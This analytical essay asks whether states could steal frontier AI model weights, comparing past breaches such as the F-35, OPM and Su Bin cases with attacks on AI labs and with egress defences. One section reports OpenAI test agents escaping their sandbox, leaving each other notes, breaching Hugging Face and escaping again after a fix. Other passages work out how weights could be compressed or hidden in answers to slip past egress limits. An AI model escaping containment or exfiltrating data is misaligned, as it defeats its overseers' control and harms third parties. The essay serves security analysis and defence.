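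The thieves apparently did not get the most sensitive information. Scientific American's *Unknown hackers steal details on U.S. Joint Strike Fighter project* cites the Journal's report that they took a lot of data on the aircraft's maintenance diagnostics but could not reach the data on its flight controls and sensors. The programme kept that data on computers with no internet connection.

Documents leaked by Edward Snowden and published in 2015 made the losses look worse. According to The Diplomat (2015), they describe Chinese efforts to acquire the design of the F-35's radar, including the number and types of its modules, and detailed engine schematics. The documents also give a figure of 50 terabytes, but Washington Free Beacon reports that this covers all American defence and government networks, not just the F-35. The F-35 programme office replied that the documents showed only unclassified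 data, according to The Washington Times (2015). The office had an interest in saying so, but its statement is compatible with the leak, because some useful details about a radar may be unclassified and sit on a contractor's ordinary network while the most sensitive ones stay on an isolated one.

### The prosecution of Su Bin

The best evidence of how such thefts worked comes from the criminal case against Su Bin, a Chinese businessman living in Canada who sold aviation equipment. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Plea Agreement for Defendant Su Bin*, he admitted conspiring with two people in China from 2008 to 2014 to steal military data from American companies. The department's sentencing announcement, *Chinese National Who Conspired to Hack into U.S. Defense Contractors' Systems Sentenced*, describes the conspiracy as involving Chinese military officers. He received 46 months in prison.

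Su suggested companies and executives to target, and one of the officers did the hacking and sent Su lists of the accessible files. Su then marked the ones worth stealing. One list of files about Boeing's C-17 transport aircraft ran to 1,467 pages and, according to Defense One's *US arrests Chinese aerospace exec in hacking conspiracy* (2014), covered 50,000 files. Su highlighted 146 files and folders. He also translated some of the stolen material into Chinese and helped write reports explaining its value.

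The case establishes much less about the F-35 than news reports alleged. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Government's Response to Defendant Su Bin's Position with Respect to Sentencing* (2016) describes one stolen document in detail, a flight test plan that Lockheed Martin completed in 2001. The plan set out how many test aircraft the company would build, which components it would test and with what instruments. Lockheed's engineers had spent almost 60,000 hours on it. A rival could learn a lot from such a plan about how to develop a fighter, but could not build one from it. Prosecutors also conceded that they did not know which company's network some of the stolen files had come from.

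The amount the group took is uncertain too. Prosecutors cited one officer's claim to have stolen 85,000 files about the C-17, while The Register (2016) reports a claim of 630,000 files, or 65 gigabytes. Both numbers came from the hackers, who had a reason to exaggerate because they were asking for support to continue their work in at least one report. Even 65 gigabytes is only about a thirtieth of the size of a trillion-parameter model.

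### Did China build a copy?

Ladish showed the F-35 beside a "copycat fighter" that he said China had built using a lot of the stolen designs. The aircraft usually described this way is the J-31, also called the FC-31, which first flew in 2012. The Diplomat reported in 2015 that experts had long thought the F-35 had influenced parts of the J-31 and of another Chinese fighter, the J-20. Most of them doubted a Chinese executive's boast that the J-31 was better than the F-35.

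The J-31 is not strictly a copy of the F-35. It has two engines instead of one, and its early prototypes flew with Russian engines even though China had reportedly obtained American engine schematics. China did not publicly unveil the land-based production version, the J-35A, until November 2024, 15 years after the theft made the news. The stolen designs may have saved Chinese engineers a lot of trial and error, but nobody outside China can say how much.

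The C-17 theft raises the same problem. AINonline (2016) notes that people have credited Su's data with helping China develop a similar transport, the Y-20. But the Y-20's basic design was probably well advanced when Su marked up his list, because the plane first flew only three years later, in January 2013.

Ladish also said that the United States had spent more than $50 billion on the F-35's intellectual property alone. That is close to the Pentagon's 2012 estimate of about $55 billion for developing the whole aircraft, which included building and flying test aircraft. The figure is a reasonable measure of what a country would spend to develop such a fighter from scratch, but not of the value of what China took. In the Su case, prosecutors valued seven C-17 manuals at $1.5 million to $1.9 million, based on what it would cost to write them. At the $200 hourly engineering rate they used for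 those manuals, the F-35 test plan would come to about $12 million. The terabytes reported in 2009 may have been worth far more, but without a public inventory, their value can't be calculated.

### How intruders emptied OPM's files

The Office of Personnel Management held application forms for security clearances, which ask about debts, drug use, mental health and foreign contacts. Republicans on the House Oversight Committee published a long investigation of the thefts in September 2016. Nextgov's *Congressional Probe Says OPM Hackers Arrived in 2012* (2016) summarises the investigation's account of four thefts.

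| When | What the intruders copied |
|---|---|
| Between July 2012 and early 2014 | Manuals and plans of OPM's computer systems, possibly more |
| July and August 2014 | Background checks covering 21.5 million people |
| December 2014 | 4.2 million personnel records, held at an Interior Department data centre |
| From 26 March 2015 | Fingerprints of 5.6 million people |

Ladish's figure of 22 million is therefore about right as a count of people. OPM's first public count of the stolen fingerprints was much too low. CHDS records that OPM put the number at about 1.1 million in July 2015.

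OPM learned of an intruder on 20 March 2014, when the government's computer emergency team told it that data was leaving its network. It watched the intruder to learn what he wanted. On 7 May, according to Krebs on Security (2016), a second intruder logged in with a password belonging to KeyPoint, a background-check contractor, and installed a backdoor. On 27 May OPM expelled the first intruder in an operation it called the "Big Bang", and thought it had solved the problem. The second intruder stayed for almost another year and carried out the three largest thefts. OPM found the first sign of him on 15 April 2015, nearly three years after the earliest known break-in.

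The OPM case is a warning about DasSarma's plan to notice attacks early and contain them. OPM noticed one attack, and that success made it overconfident. By then the intruders also had the manuals, which the committee called a roadmap to OPM's systems. A lab that finds someone copying its internal documentation should probably expect a second, better-informed attempt.

### The missing defences

In *The OPM Data Breach* (2016), the House Oversight Committee judged the breach preventable and blamed OPM's leaders for ignoring repeated warnings from their own inspector general. About 99 percent of users needed only a password to log in to the network, although the government had long required federal agencies to use a second login step. Before March 2014, OPM did not record traffic in and out of the system that handled background checks, so nobody will ever know everything the first intruder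 took. The committee's chairman, Jason Chaffetz, said at a June 2015 hearing that about 80 percent of OPM's technology spending since 2008 had gone to outdated systems (House Oversight Committee, 2015).

The committee concluded that a second login step for remote access would have cut off the intruder's access. It would certainly have made the stolen KeyPoint password much less useful in May 2014. But it might not have removed someone who already had a backdoor, and according to the committee, OPM introduced the measure in early 2015, around the time the fingerprint data was stolen. The committee's Democrats did not endorse the report. Their senior member, Elijah Cummings, argued that it was too lenient on contractors, since the second intruder had got in with a contractor's password.

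The OPM breach does not belong in step 1 of the argument, which concerns organisations with strong defences. The files were very valuable, and Ladish is right that the government had strong reasons to protect them, but it didn't. Like the case of Microsoft's old signing key, the breach is better evidence of neglect than of what a determined attacker can overcome.

### Did the theft expose CIA officers?

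Ladish said that the CIA had kept its own staff's files elsewhere, and that this exposed its officers. Many of them pose as State Department diplomats, so China could infer that a supposed diplomat with no file at OPM worked for the CIA. Ladish said that the United States then had to withdraw officers from posts around the world.

American officials described this danger. HeraldNet's *CIA pulled officers from Beijing after breach of federal personnel records* cites anonymous current and former officials who said the CIA had withdrawn a number of officers from the US embassy in Beijing as a precaution. A US official told CNNMoney (2015) that the United States was pulling spies from China. Neither report mentions withdrawals from anywhere else or shows that China had identified an officer this way. James Clapper, then director of national intelligence, said the agencies did not know exactly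 whose records the thieves had.

Ladish may also have been thinking of Foreign Policy's *China Used Stolen Data to Expose CIA Operatives in Africa and Europe*. Former officials told the magazine that from about 2013, Chinese intelligence was quickly identifying undercover CIA officers who flew into African and European countries, sometimes as soon as they cleared passport control. The officials suspected that China was combining several stolen collections, including travel and health data. But the thieves copied OPM's background checks in the summer of 2014, so those files cannot explain the identifications in 2013. An earlier, unrecorded theft from OPM could have contributed, though there is no way to check. Ladish's account of the method is therefore plausible, but it claims withdrawals on a larger scale than the evidence supports.

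### What the two cases show about stealing weights

Stuxnet did not show whether a state could get a large file out of a guarded network. The F-35 and OPM thefts show that states can copy valuable data in bulk without the owner noticing in time to stop them. But the networks they copied from were probably much easier targets than a well-run store of model weights would be. OPM's network was barely monitored, and the F-35 files were spread among the many companies that build the plane. Ladish argued that hackers broke into the less secure companies and used them to reach others. That is likely, since attackers often enter through suppliers, but the public evidence does not show what route they took.

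A lab may have to trust a cloud company with its weights, but it doesn't need to send copies to dozens of subcontractors. It could also limit how much data leaves the few servers that hold them, whereas engineers at aircraft companies exchange large files all day. If the 2009 reports are right, the F-35 programme's isolated computers kept the flight control and sensor data safe from intruders who took terabytes of other data. This is only modest evidence for isolation, because the reports rely on anonymous officials and nobody knows how hard the intruders tried to reach those computers.

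Weights also differ from the other two secrets because a partial copy is worth little. Su's partners could profit from 146 well-chosen files and folders, and half of OPM's records would still have covered more than ten million people, but a model will not run with half its weights missing. A lab that interrupts the copying partway may therefore lose almost nothing, although a thief missing only a small part might be able to repair the model with further training.

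### Using what was stolen

If the thief does get a complete copy, the lab is worse off than Lockheed Martin was.

| | Aircraft designs | Personnel files | Model weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the thief still needs | Factories, materials, engines and test flights | Analysts and other data to compare | Suitable chips, software to run the model, and engineers |
| Likely delay before use | Years | Little, for looking someone up | Days or weeks |
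| How long the theft stays useful | Decades | Decades | Until better models are available |

China had to turn whatever it took from the F-35 programme into a working aircraft, which gave the United States years to respond. Weights are already a finished product, and two terabytes of them would fit in the memory of 25 chips with 80 gigabytes each. Running the model would take a few more chips for working space, and a state could easily obtain that many. It would also need to know how the parts of the model fit together, but it could probably work this out from the file or steal the lab's code as well.

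A thief would need far more chips to match the lab than to run one copy of the model, whether to offer it to millions of people or to set thousands of copies to work on research. This is a real obstacle for a small state but a lesser one for China, which has large data centres and companies that already run big models. A thief who took only the weights would also not learn how to train the next model, and the stolen one would fall behind as the lab released better ones. Michael Hayden, the former CIA director, said in ODNI's *Cyber Aware Case Study* that OPM's data would stay useful to China until the people in it "age off".

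Ladish pointed out that labs hope to use their future models to do research on AI safety, and a thief could use the same models to develop more capable AI. Unlike a stolen aircraft design, a stolen model that was good enough at research might help to invent its successor. The time a lab would have to react after a theft therefore depends on how capable the stolen model is and how many chips the thief has.

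## Attacks on AI companies themselves

The thefts of aircraft designs and personnel files are evidence about AI labs only by analogy. Attackers have also targeted AI companies and their suppliers directly, and those attacks are better evidence of what a thief can get from a lab. The table also includes Twitter and Nvidia because Ladish and Heim based part of their argument on them.

| Target | Date | Attacker | Route | What the attacker got | Secret weights? |
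|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter | July 2020 | A 17-year-old and associates | Phone calls to staff | Control of famous accounts | No |
| Nvidia | February 2022 | Lapsus$, mostly teenagers | Probably stolen logins | Source code, staff passwords | None reported |
| Google | 2022 to 2023 | An employee, Linwei Ding | Personal cloud account | Files on chips and data centres | None listed |
| OpenAI | Early 2023 | Probably a private individual | Not public | Staff discussions | No |
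| OpenAI | May 2024 | A suspected Chinese group | Emails with malicious attachments | Nothing, according to OpenAI | No |
| Several American labs | 2024 to 2026 | Chinese AI companies, allegedly | Public interfaces | Models' answers | No |
| OpenAI | March 2026 | Hackers linked to North Korea | Infected software package | Code running in an app-signing process | No |
| Anthropic | April 2026 | Contractors at its suppliers | Flaw in a data platform | Use of a restricted model | No |
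| Hugging Face | July 2026 | OpenAI's own models | Exposed passwords and software flaws | Logins, code, test files | None listed |

### Teenagers at Twitter and Nvidia

Writers on AI draw a simple inference from these two cases: if teenagers can break into a large technology company, a state surely can.

In July 2020 Graham Ivan Clark, a 17-year-old in Florida, and his associates phoned Twitter employees who were working from home, pretended to be from the IT department, and sent them to a copy of Twitter's login page. When an employee typed a password there, the hackers entered it on the real page, which triggered a real request for the second login step. Some employees approved it. The hackers reached an internal tool for managing accounts and tweeted from 45 accounts, including Barack Obama's and Elon Musk's, promising to double any bitcoin people sent. They collected about $118,000. Physical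 security keys like Google's would have defeated the fake page.

Lapsus$ broke into Nvidia in February 2022. The company has never explained how, though the group's messages suggest it was using the remote-access system for employees. Nvidia confirmed that the hackers had taken staff passwords and some proprietary information. Lapsus$ published source code and threatened to release more unless Nvidia removed limits on cryptocurrency mining from its graphics cards. Other criminals soon used two old Nvidia signing certificates from the leak to make malware look legitimate. In 2023 a London jury found that two British teenagers had taken part in the group's attacks.

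The inference is valid, since a state can also phone an employee or buy a password, but it supports only the mildest version of the argument. The Cyber Safety Review Board's 2023 findings on Lapsus$ support Ladish and Heim more than DasSarma on whether companies can stop such attacks. The Board found that the group used simple methods, such as bribing insiders and hijacking phone numbers to receive login codes, and that companies with stronger login steps and quick detection resisted the attacks much better.

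The amount of data Lapsus$ claimed to have taken from Nvidia is more worrying. The group said it had about a terabyte, which is half the size of the weights of a trillion-parameter frontier model. If that is true, a few amateurs moved that much data out of a major chip company. Nvidia never confirmed the amount, and the first archive Lapsus$ published held only about 20 gigabytes.

### Early attacks on OpenAI

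The New York Times reported in July 2024 that a hacker had entered an online forum where OpenAI employees discussed their work, and taken details about the design of the company's technology. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. Executives told staff about the breach in April 2023 but did not tell the public. According to The Blaze's *Hacker stole OpenAI secrets in 2023*, they did not disclose it publicly because the hacker had not obtained information about customers or partners. They also believed that the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government, and they did not inform the FBI. Aschenbrenner, who worked at OpenAI at the time, later called the breach a "major security incident".

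How much the hacker learned depends on what the employees had written, which OpenAI has not published. The case still supports the earlier judgement that algorithmic secrets are much more exposed than weights. Apparently one person without a state's resources obtained some of these secrets, and the public learned of it from a newspaper more than a year later.

An attempt by a more capable group failed. In May 2024 hackers whom OpenAI suspects of working from China emailed some of its employees, posing as ChatGPT users who needed help. The emails carried an attachment that would have installed a program for controlling the victim's computer and copying files. OpenAI said in October 2024 that its security systems had stopped the messages before they reached staff's work inboxes. The emails relied on someone opening the attachment and, as far as is known, used no zero-day, so blocking them is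 weak evidence of how OpenAI would cope with a state that had made it a top priority.

### An insider at Google

Google rebuilt its login system after Operation Aurora, but Linwei Ding was a Google software engineer and did not need to steal a login. According to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, he uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential information to his personal Google Cloud account between May 2022 and April 2023, while he was in talks with one Chinese technology company and founding another. The files described Google's AI chips and the software that links thousands of them into a supercomputer. The department listed no model weights among the secrets.

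Prosecutors said Ding had avoided detection by pasting text from Google's files into a notes app on his work laptop and saving the notes as PDFs. A colleague scanned Ding's badge at a Google building while Ding was in China, so he appeared to be at work. Google found the uploads only in late December 2023, after learning that he had presented himself to investors in Beijing as the head of his own company.

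A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. In August Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage counts because he found too little evidence that Ding had intended or known that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government (Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). Chhabria let the trade-secret convictions stand, sentenced Ding to a day less than a year in prison, and ordered him to pay more than $189,000 in restitution (Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup*, 2026). The State Department has since sanctioned Ding's business network, and he is appealing (MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*).

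After the August ruling, the case no longer counts as a proven state operation, but it still reflects badly on Google's internal controls. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* quotes Chhabria calling the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", yet Ding kept it up for about a year. An intelligence service that recruited and coached an engineer in a similar position would probably do better. It is less clear whether such an engineer could copy weights the same way, because two terabytes of data is too much to paste into a notes app.

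### Copying a model by questioning it

A company can also imitate a rival's model without breaking in, through a method called distillation. It opens many accounts, asks the rival's model large numbers of questions, and trains its own model on the answers. The new model has different weights and is usually less capable than the original, but it can acquire many of the same skills at much lower cost.

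OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had evidence that the Chinese company DeepSeek had distilled its models. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude. CyberScoop reports that Anthropic has since accused seven China-based labs, including Alibaba and Xiaomi, of further campaigns. Anthropic competes with these companies, but the American government has made similar accusations. *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities* (Townsend, 2026) reports that the NSA, CISA and the FBI warned in September that Chinese companies were distilling American frontier models. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) puts the number of companies at six and lists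 the targets as Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok.

Labs have begun to make distillation less useful. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a summary on the security blog ai.rud.is, Anthropic shows users a summary of a model's reasoning instead of the full text. On one of its newest models, it also has a smaller model paraphrase the comments the main model writes between steps of a task. Anthropic tested these measures by training other models on the altered text. Those models gained clearly less skill at coding and hacking, but the results for biology were mixed. Anthropic calls the defences "not yet highly robust" against deliberate attempts to get around them.

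Distillation doesn't show that anyone can steal weights. In 2024 researchers recovered one layer of the weights of two older OpenAI models through the public interface for less than $20, but their method could not extract the remaining layers. The distillation allegations are better evidence for step 3 of the argument, that others will go to great lengths to obtain what labs have. Anthropic expects stealing weights to become relatively more attractive as labs close off ways of copying a model through its interface.

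### Infected packages and careless suppliers

AI developers have already suffered small versions of the SolarWinds attack. In December 2022 someone uploaded a malicious package under the name of a component of PyTorch, the most widely used software for training models. For five days, people who installed PyTorch's test version could get the malicious package, which copied login keys and other files from their computers. In March 2026 criminals added password-stealing code to LiteLLM, a package that connects programs to many companies' AI models. One victim was Mercor, a startup that hires experts to produce training data for labs, and Meta afterwards suspended its work with the company. Such a supplier has no access to weights, but the tasks it receives can reveal how a lab trains its models.

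A week after the LiteLLM attack, hackers whom Google linked to North Korea put a backdoor into axios, a package that millions of programs use to fetch data from the web. OpenAI found that its process for signing Mac applications had downloaded and run the infected version. The process had access to a signing certificate, which a thief could have used to pass off malware as OpenAI's software. OpenAI concluded that the hackers had probably not copied the certificate, but it issued a new one as a precaution. This attack is a closer parallel to SolarWinds than most of the other attacks on AI companies, because state hackers got code running inside a lab through a supplier. However, the package they infected was very widely used, and there is no sign that they were targeting OpenAI in particular.

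People who work for an AI company's suppliers can also gain unauthorized access to its models. In April 2026, Anthropic learned from an outside tip that a few contractors at its data-labelling companies had exploited a flaw to get an access key for its models. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the key worked for several weeks, and that for about two of those weeks it gave access to Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models. Anthropic cut off the access within 90 minutes of learning about it. It could do so because the contractors had no copy of the model; if they had stolen the weights, Anthropic could not have cut them off.

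### When the attacker is an AI system

In July 2026 an intruder broke into Hugging Face, a company whose website hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported that an autonomous AI system had carried out the whole attack, but the company did not know whose system it was. Five days later OpenAI disclosed that its own models had carried out the attack.

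OpenAI had been testing how well two of its models could find and exploit software flaws with their usual safeguards turned off. The models ran as agents on machines that were supposed to reach the internet only through a few controlled services, one of which supplied software packages. The agents found a previously unknown flaw in that service and used it to get onto the internet, where they searched Hugging Face for material to help with the test. Starting from passwords that users had left exposed online, they gained administrator-level access to parts of Hugging Face's systems and downloaded login details, four private code repositories and some test files. Along the way, they used an application hosted by the cloud company Modal that its owner had left open to anyone on the internet, a researcher told Bloomberg News (Claims Journal (2026)).

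OpenAI had missed warnings. In May its agents were using the package service to leave notes for one another. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, but on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. In early July OpenAI discovered that agents had taken over the service. It fixed the flaws it knew about and resumed testing on 7 July, but the agents got out through a different flaw the next day. OPM had made a similar mistake after expelling its first intruder in 2014. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the incident raises doubts about whether labs' safeguards can keep pace with their models.

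OpenAI lists no weights among what its agents took. One of the files they downloaded was 731 megabytes, about 2,700 times smaller than the weights of a trillion-parameter model. The incident matters to the argument mainly because it suggests that AI could make such operations cheaper. In 2024, RAND classified attackers by staff and budget, assuming that finding new flaws and moving through a network takes many skilled people. OpenAI's agents did both within days, as a by-product of a test. A state with a similar model could mount more OC4 operations for the same money, and so could a smaller state or a criminal gang. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) describes AI carrying out or coordinating most of the operations it examined. In one, criminals stole more than 2,100 access tokens from over 40 companies' cloud systems in about 34 hours.

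A human-directed attack took place in the same month, when three researchers at Hacktron, a small Indian security firm, broke into OpenAI with help from Anthropic's Claude (CBS News, *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model*, 2026). They did so as part of a bug-hunting programme, according to Rao's *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT* (2026), so their work helps OpenAI find its weaknesses. Still, three people with a commercial model are far less capable than a state service.

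AI also helps defenders. Hugging Face's own AI tools flagged the intrusion, and its staff used other AI tools to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions in hours instead of days. They first tried leading commercial models, but safeguards blocked the requests because of the real attack code in them, so the staff had to switch to GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that anyone can download. A lab can avoid this problem by using its own models without those safeguards.

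### Has a state stolen a model's weights?

News coverage up to 5 December 2026 contains no confirmed case of a state stealing the weights of a closed frontier model.

Smaller or less secret models have leaked. In October 2022 hackers took code and image-generating models from NovelAI, a small American company, and the files soon spread online. In January 2024 an employee at a customer of the French lab Mistral leaked a compressed version of an older Mistral model. Meta's LLaMA leak of 2023 is a weaker example, because Meta was already sharing those weights widely with researchers. These cases show that weights can leak when a company gives copies to customers or keeps them in an ordinary code repository, but not that anyone can take them from a lab that guards them closely.

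Some people believe that states have already stolen from AI labs. Ladish guessed in his 2024 talk that such thefts had happened, but he did not report a particular one. A month later the investor Marc Andreessen wrote that he assumed all the American AI labs were "fully penetrated" and that China was downloading their research and code every night. Andreessen gave no evidence, and he was arguing against people who wanted to keep AI models secret, a policy that makes little sense if China already has everything. Aschenbrenner nonetheless quotes the remark in *Situational Awareness*.

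The distillation campaigns count slightly against Andreessen. Chinese companies would have less reason to run thousands of fraudulent accounts if they could use the original weights. But an intelligence service might have stolen a model and kept it from Chinese companies, because a company that released a suspiciously similar product would reveal the theft. A service might also have taken research notes and code, which would help Chinese labs without making distillation pointless. Ladish's guess could therefore be right, but the public evidence doesn't strongly support it.

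### What labs say they can withstand

Anthropic is the most explicit about which attackers it does not expect to stop. When it introduced its current security standard, ASL-3, in 2025, it described the standard as protecting weights against "non-state threat actors". Its August 2026 risk report covers criminal groups, hacktivists and corporate spies, but not sophisticated insiders or states that use new chains of zero-days. Anthropic says no frontier developer can currently stop them. ai.rud.is lists ten of Anthropic's controls, including egress limits, a second person's approval for access to weights, and physical login keys. Anthropic has withheld its caveats about six of the ten, so outsiders can't tell which ones have known weaknesses.

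In December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security reviews had placed both Anthropic and OpenAI at or just below RAND's SL3, the level meant to stop criminal syndicates. Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies, told the newspaper that this was well below what they would need against China. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) reports Anthropic's objection that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems. This is a fair objection to the exact rating, but Anthropic's own exclusions support much the same conclusion. Ladish had guessed in early 2024 that most labs were between SL2 and SL3. If he and the reviewers are both right, the two companies have risen by at most one level in nearly three years, while their models have become far more valuable.

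Rosen thought the labs would need to isolate their systems, control their suppliers more strictly and give fewer employees access to secrets. *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) notes that these measures could slow the development of new models. Anne Neuberger, who had led the White House's response to SolarWinds, said the government should require labs to do more. Rosen also wanted the government to share classified warnings and expertise with them.

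OpenAI and Google DeepMind have been less direct. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities, requires strong security for its most capable models and lists measures such as limiting access and vetting suppliers, but does not specify which attackers these should stop. The 2025 versions of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework use RAND's scale. They recommend roughly SL2 for models that could help with weapons or cyberattacks, and SL4 for a model that could automate AI research. These are recommendations, not claims about how well Google protects its models today. SL4 is designed to stop the routine operations of leading state services, so even a lab that met Google DeepMind's highest recommendation would not be claiming to stop a top-priority operation.

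## How an AI lab's secrets and entry points compare with those in the cases

The table sets the famous operations beside a theft of model weights from an AI lab.

| Case | Attacker's aim | Way in | Asset | Size | People who need direct access | Basic defences in place? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pegasus | Watch individuals | Message that needs no tap | Contents of a phone | Gigabytes | One | Varied; some phones were out of date |
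| SolarWinds | Espionage | Infected software update | Email, documents, source code | Not public | Many staff | Lax at SolarWinds, strong at FireEye |
| Stuxnet | Sabotage | USB stick or contractor's laptop | Centrifuge controls | Half a megabyte, going in | Engineers and contractors | Air gap, but nobody checked contractors' devices |
| Operation Aurora | Read activists' email, copy code | Browser zero-day | Login system's source code | Not public | Many engineers | Probably, by 2009 standards |
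| Exchange Server, SharePoint | Mostly espionage | Zero-days in customers' servers | Email, files, keys | Not public | Each victim's staff | Varied |
| Storm-0558 | Read officials' email | Stolen signing key | The key, then mailboxes | Key: a few kilobytes at most | Very few for the key | No |
| Midnight Blizzard | Learn what Microsoft knew | Guessed password | Email, source code | Not public | Many staff | No second login step |
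| F-35 | Copy military technology | Contractors' networks | Technical data | Several terabytes, reportedly | Engineers at many companies | Unclear; the most sensitive data was offline |
| OPM | Collect files on officials | Contractor's password | Background checks | 21.5 million people | Many staff and contractors | No |
| AI lab | Run or study the model | Any of the above, or an insider | Model weights | About 2 terabytes | Tens, if the lab is strict | Mostly, at the leading labs |

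Few victims have published how many people could reach the stolen data, so that column is a rough judgement. Model weights are unusual because they are one very large file that very few people need to read directly. The F-35 data was about as large, but engineers at many companies worked with it every day. Few people needed to read Microsoft's signing key, but it was a tiny file.

### How long it takes to copy the weights

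A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes. Copying it over a 1-gigabit-per-second connection would take about 4.4 hours. If the lab limits outgoing data to 1 gigabyte a day, the same copy takes about 5.5 years, and the model will be obsolete before the thief has all of it.

A thief may not need to copy all of a model's weights. RAND advises labs to assume that an attacker will copy only 4 of the 16 bits in each weight, because models still work reasonably well at that precision. Many models also consist of specialised parts, and RAND thought that even a quarter of such a model's weights might give a thief dangerous capabilities. It therefore recommends setting limits as if the weights were at least ten times smaller. In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) estimate that attackers could shrink weights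 by a factor of 16 to 100 with little loss of quality. Their main test used a model with only 1.5 billion parameters, so the result for frontier models is uncertain, though they found signs that larger models are easier to compress.

| What leaves the lab | Size | At 1 gigabit per second | At 1 gigabyte per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full weights | 2 terabytes | 4.4 hours | 5.5 years |
| Weights at 4 bits each | 500 gigabytes | 67 minutes | 1.4 years |
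| Weights shrunk 16 times | 125 gigabytes | 17 minutes | 4 months |
| Weights shrunk 100 times | 20 gigabytes | Under 3 minutes | 20 days |
| A signing key, or a method described in 100 words | Under a few kilobytes | An instant | An instant |

A slow theft gives the lab more chances to notice it. Brown and colleagues model this with a fixed chance of detection each day. If that chance is 1 percent, a thief who needs 20 days stays unnoticed with probability 0.99²⁰, or about 82 percent. The probability falls to 28 percent over 125 days and to almost zero over 2,000. An egress limit therefore works best at a lab that also watches its network, which OPM did not do.

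### Brundage's vault and its limits

Brundage bases much of his optimism on the size of the weights. He argues that a lab can keep them in something like a deep vault, because almost everyone who uses a model, including most of the lab's own researchers, needs only its answers. In his sketch, several people must approve any transfer of weights out of a data centre. Hardware and software at both ends of each cable let through only approved kinds of queries and answers, up to a daily limit, and several people watch anyone who goes near the chips. He wants this protection only for the most important models, and aims to make stealing one cost much more than training an equivalent.

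Capping how much data can leave the servers is difficult for any lab with a popular product. Brown and colleagues assume that an average user receives ten pages of 500 words a day. At six bytes a word, that is 30 kilobytes, so 100 million users would receive 3 terabytes a day, which is more than the size of the full weights. A cap high enough to serve those users would let an attacker who controlled the servers send out all the weights within a day by hiding pieces of them in ordinary answers. The experts RAND interviewed debated such caps heatedly, with some considering them extremely useful and cheap and others thinking they would not work and would badly disrupt legitimate use. The experts may have disagreed partly because they had different systems in mind, since a cap suits a research model with a few hundred users much better than a public chatbot.

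A lab can also check whether its model would have produced the answers being sent out, since a thief could hide the weights in them. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) tested this method in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*. They estimate that for a 1-terabyte model with about a terabyte of traffic a day, checking would lengthen the theft from about one day to more than 200. A thief who could also shrink the weights to a sixteenth of their size would need only about 12 days. The tests covered models of at most 30 billion parameters, and the method works only if the computers doing the checking are secure.

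A lab can also compress the model's answers, which allows a tighter cap. Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026), in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, compressed chatbot text to about a tenth of its size without losing anything, and to about 3 percent by first having the model shorten its answers. This helps less if the thief can compress the weights too. If text shrinks tenfold and weights sixteenfold, the lab is slightly worse off than with no compression.

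The same researchers tried a much stricter arrangement, in which a powerful model answers only ten yes-or-no questions from a weaker one. On easier tests, the weaker model then solved 23 to 72 percent of the problems that only stronger models had solved before, and on harder tests it solved 7 to 38 percent. But on many of the tests it did nearly as well when it answered its own questions, so much of the gain came from rechecking its work. Few customers would accept ten yes-or-no answers in place of the powerful model itself.

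A popular model also runs in many data centres, each with its own copy of the weights, and a thief needs to get into only one of them. An attacker with access to several could take a different part from each and finish sooner. In *Security*, a May 2025 talk on protecting data centres, Thiergart (2025) said that researchers' laptops sometimes still held weights, though she expected labs to reduce this. Capping a data centre's traffic would not protect the copies on laptops.

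Researchers' own tools also make the weights harder to protect. According to RAND, popular software for debugging models and studying how they work inside reads the weights directly. RAND suggests letting researchers run any code on a closed server but limiting each of them to 1 gigabyte of output a month, with about 50 such accounts. At that rate, one researcher would need more than 40 years to copy a trillion-parameter model at 4 bits per weight. An attacker who controlled all 50 accounts would need ten months, which is slow but still a risk.

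### What labs have built so far

Anthropic announced in May 2025 that it had put "preliminary" egress limits around its weights, one of more than 100 security controls in its ASL-3 standard. These limits are the most direct sign that a lab has started building something like Brundage's vault.

Confidential computing is less advanced. It keeps data encrypted except inside the processor that is using it, so someone who takes over the rest of the machine cannot read the weights. In 2024, RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that it was the right next step, but it was not ready for production use. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, March 2026) still found gaps. Nvidia's Blackwell chips depend on the server's main processor for part of the protection, and the manufacturers' guarantees don't cover attacks by anyone who can physically handle the hardware. New security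 features take years to design into chips, so labs that want them by 2029 need to ask for them now.

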